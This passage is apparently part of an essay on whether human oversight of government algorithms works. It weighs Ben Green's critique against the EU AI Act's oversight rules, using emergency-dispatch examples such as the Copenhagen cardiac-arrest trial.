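The best-known case against relying on such rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms. Green compared the tasks that 41 policies give people with research on how people use algorithms' advice. Green argues that people mostly cannot do these tasks, such as catching an algorithm's errors, and that the policies therefore make flawed systems seem acceptable. An agency can point to the person who checks, and that person may then take the blame.

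The experiments on time pressure and double checks strongly support the first step. The evidence for the second step is weaker because that step concerns why agencies adopt systems, which experiments on overseers cannot show. Seattle's repeated assurance that dispatchers make the final decision fits the argument, though the city might have bought the software anyway.

The EU exempts preparatory tools from its requirements for high-risk AI. The European Commission applies this exemption to a flood-risk tool because analysts and a commander will evaluate and confirm its output. The exemption therefore depends partly on the expected human check, but nobody has to show that the check works. For tools that evaluate emergency calls, however, the Commission does not accept the presence of a human decision-maker as grounds for exemption.

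The best reply to Green is that oversight does not have to be the only safeguard. Under Article 14, it is meant especially for risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. An overseer who misses many errors can still be useful if they know something missing from the software's data, such as that the northern road is flooded. Removing the overseer would leave the same software in use with nobody on duty who could stop it.

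This reply answers the claim that oversight is useless, but it does not justify assuming that oversight works. It is also compatible with Green's own proposal, which would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight is effective, and submit both to public review before deployment. The AI Act requires less. A deployer's rights assessment must describe the oversight measures but need not show that they work, so a county could comply by describing its reject button.

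The kind of evidence Green wants is hard for a small agency to gather. The Copenhagen trial ran for more than a year and still could not rule out a modest benefit. It examined 169,049 calls and found 654 flagged arrests. At that rate, a centre that takes 20,000 calls a year would have about 77 flagged arrests annually and need about nine years to reach the 712 that Blomberg and colleagues had planned for. Centres that use the same software could pool their calls, and the provider is the obvious party to organise the trial because they are all its customers.
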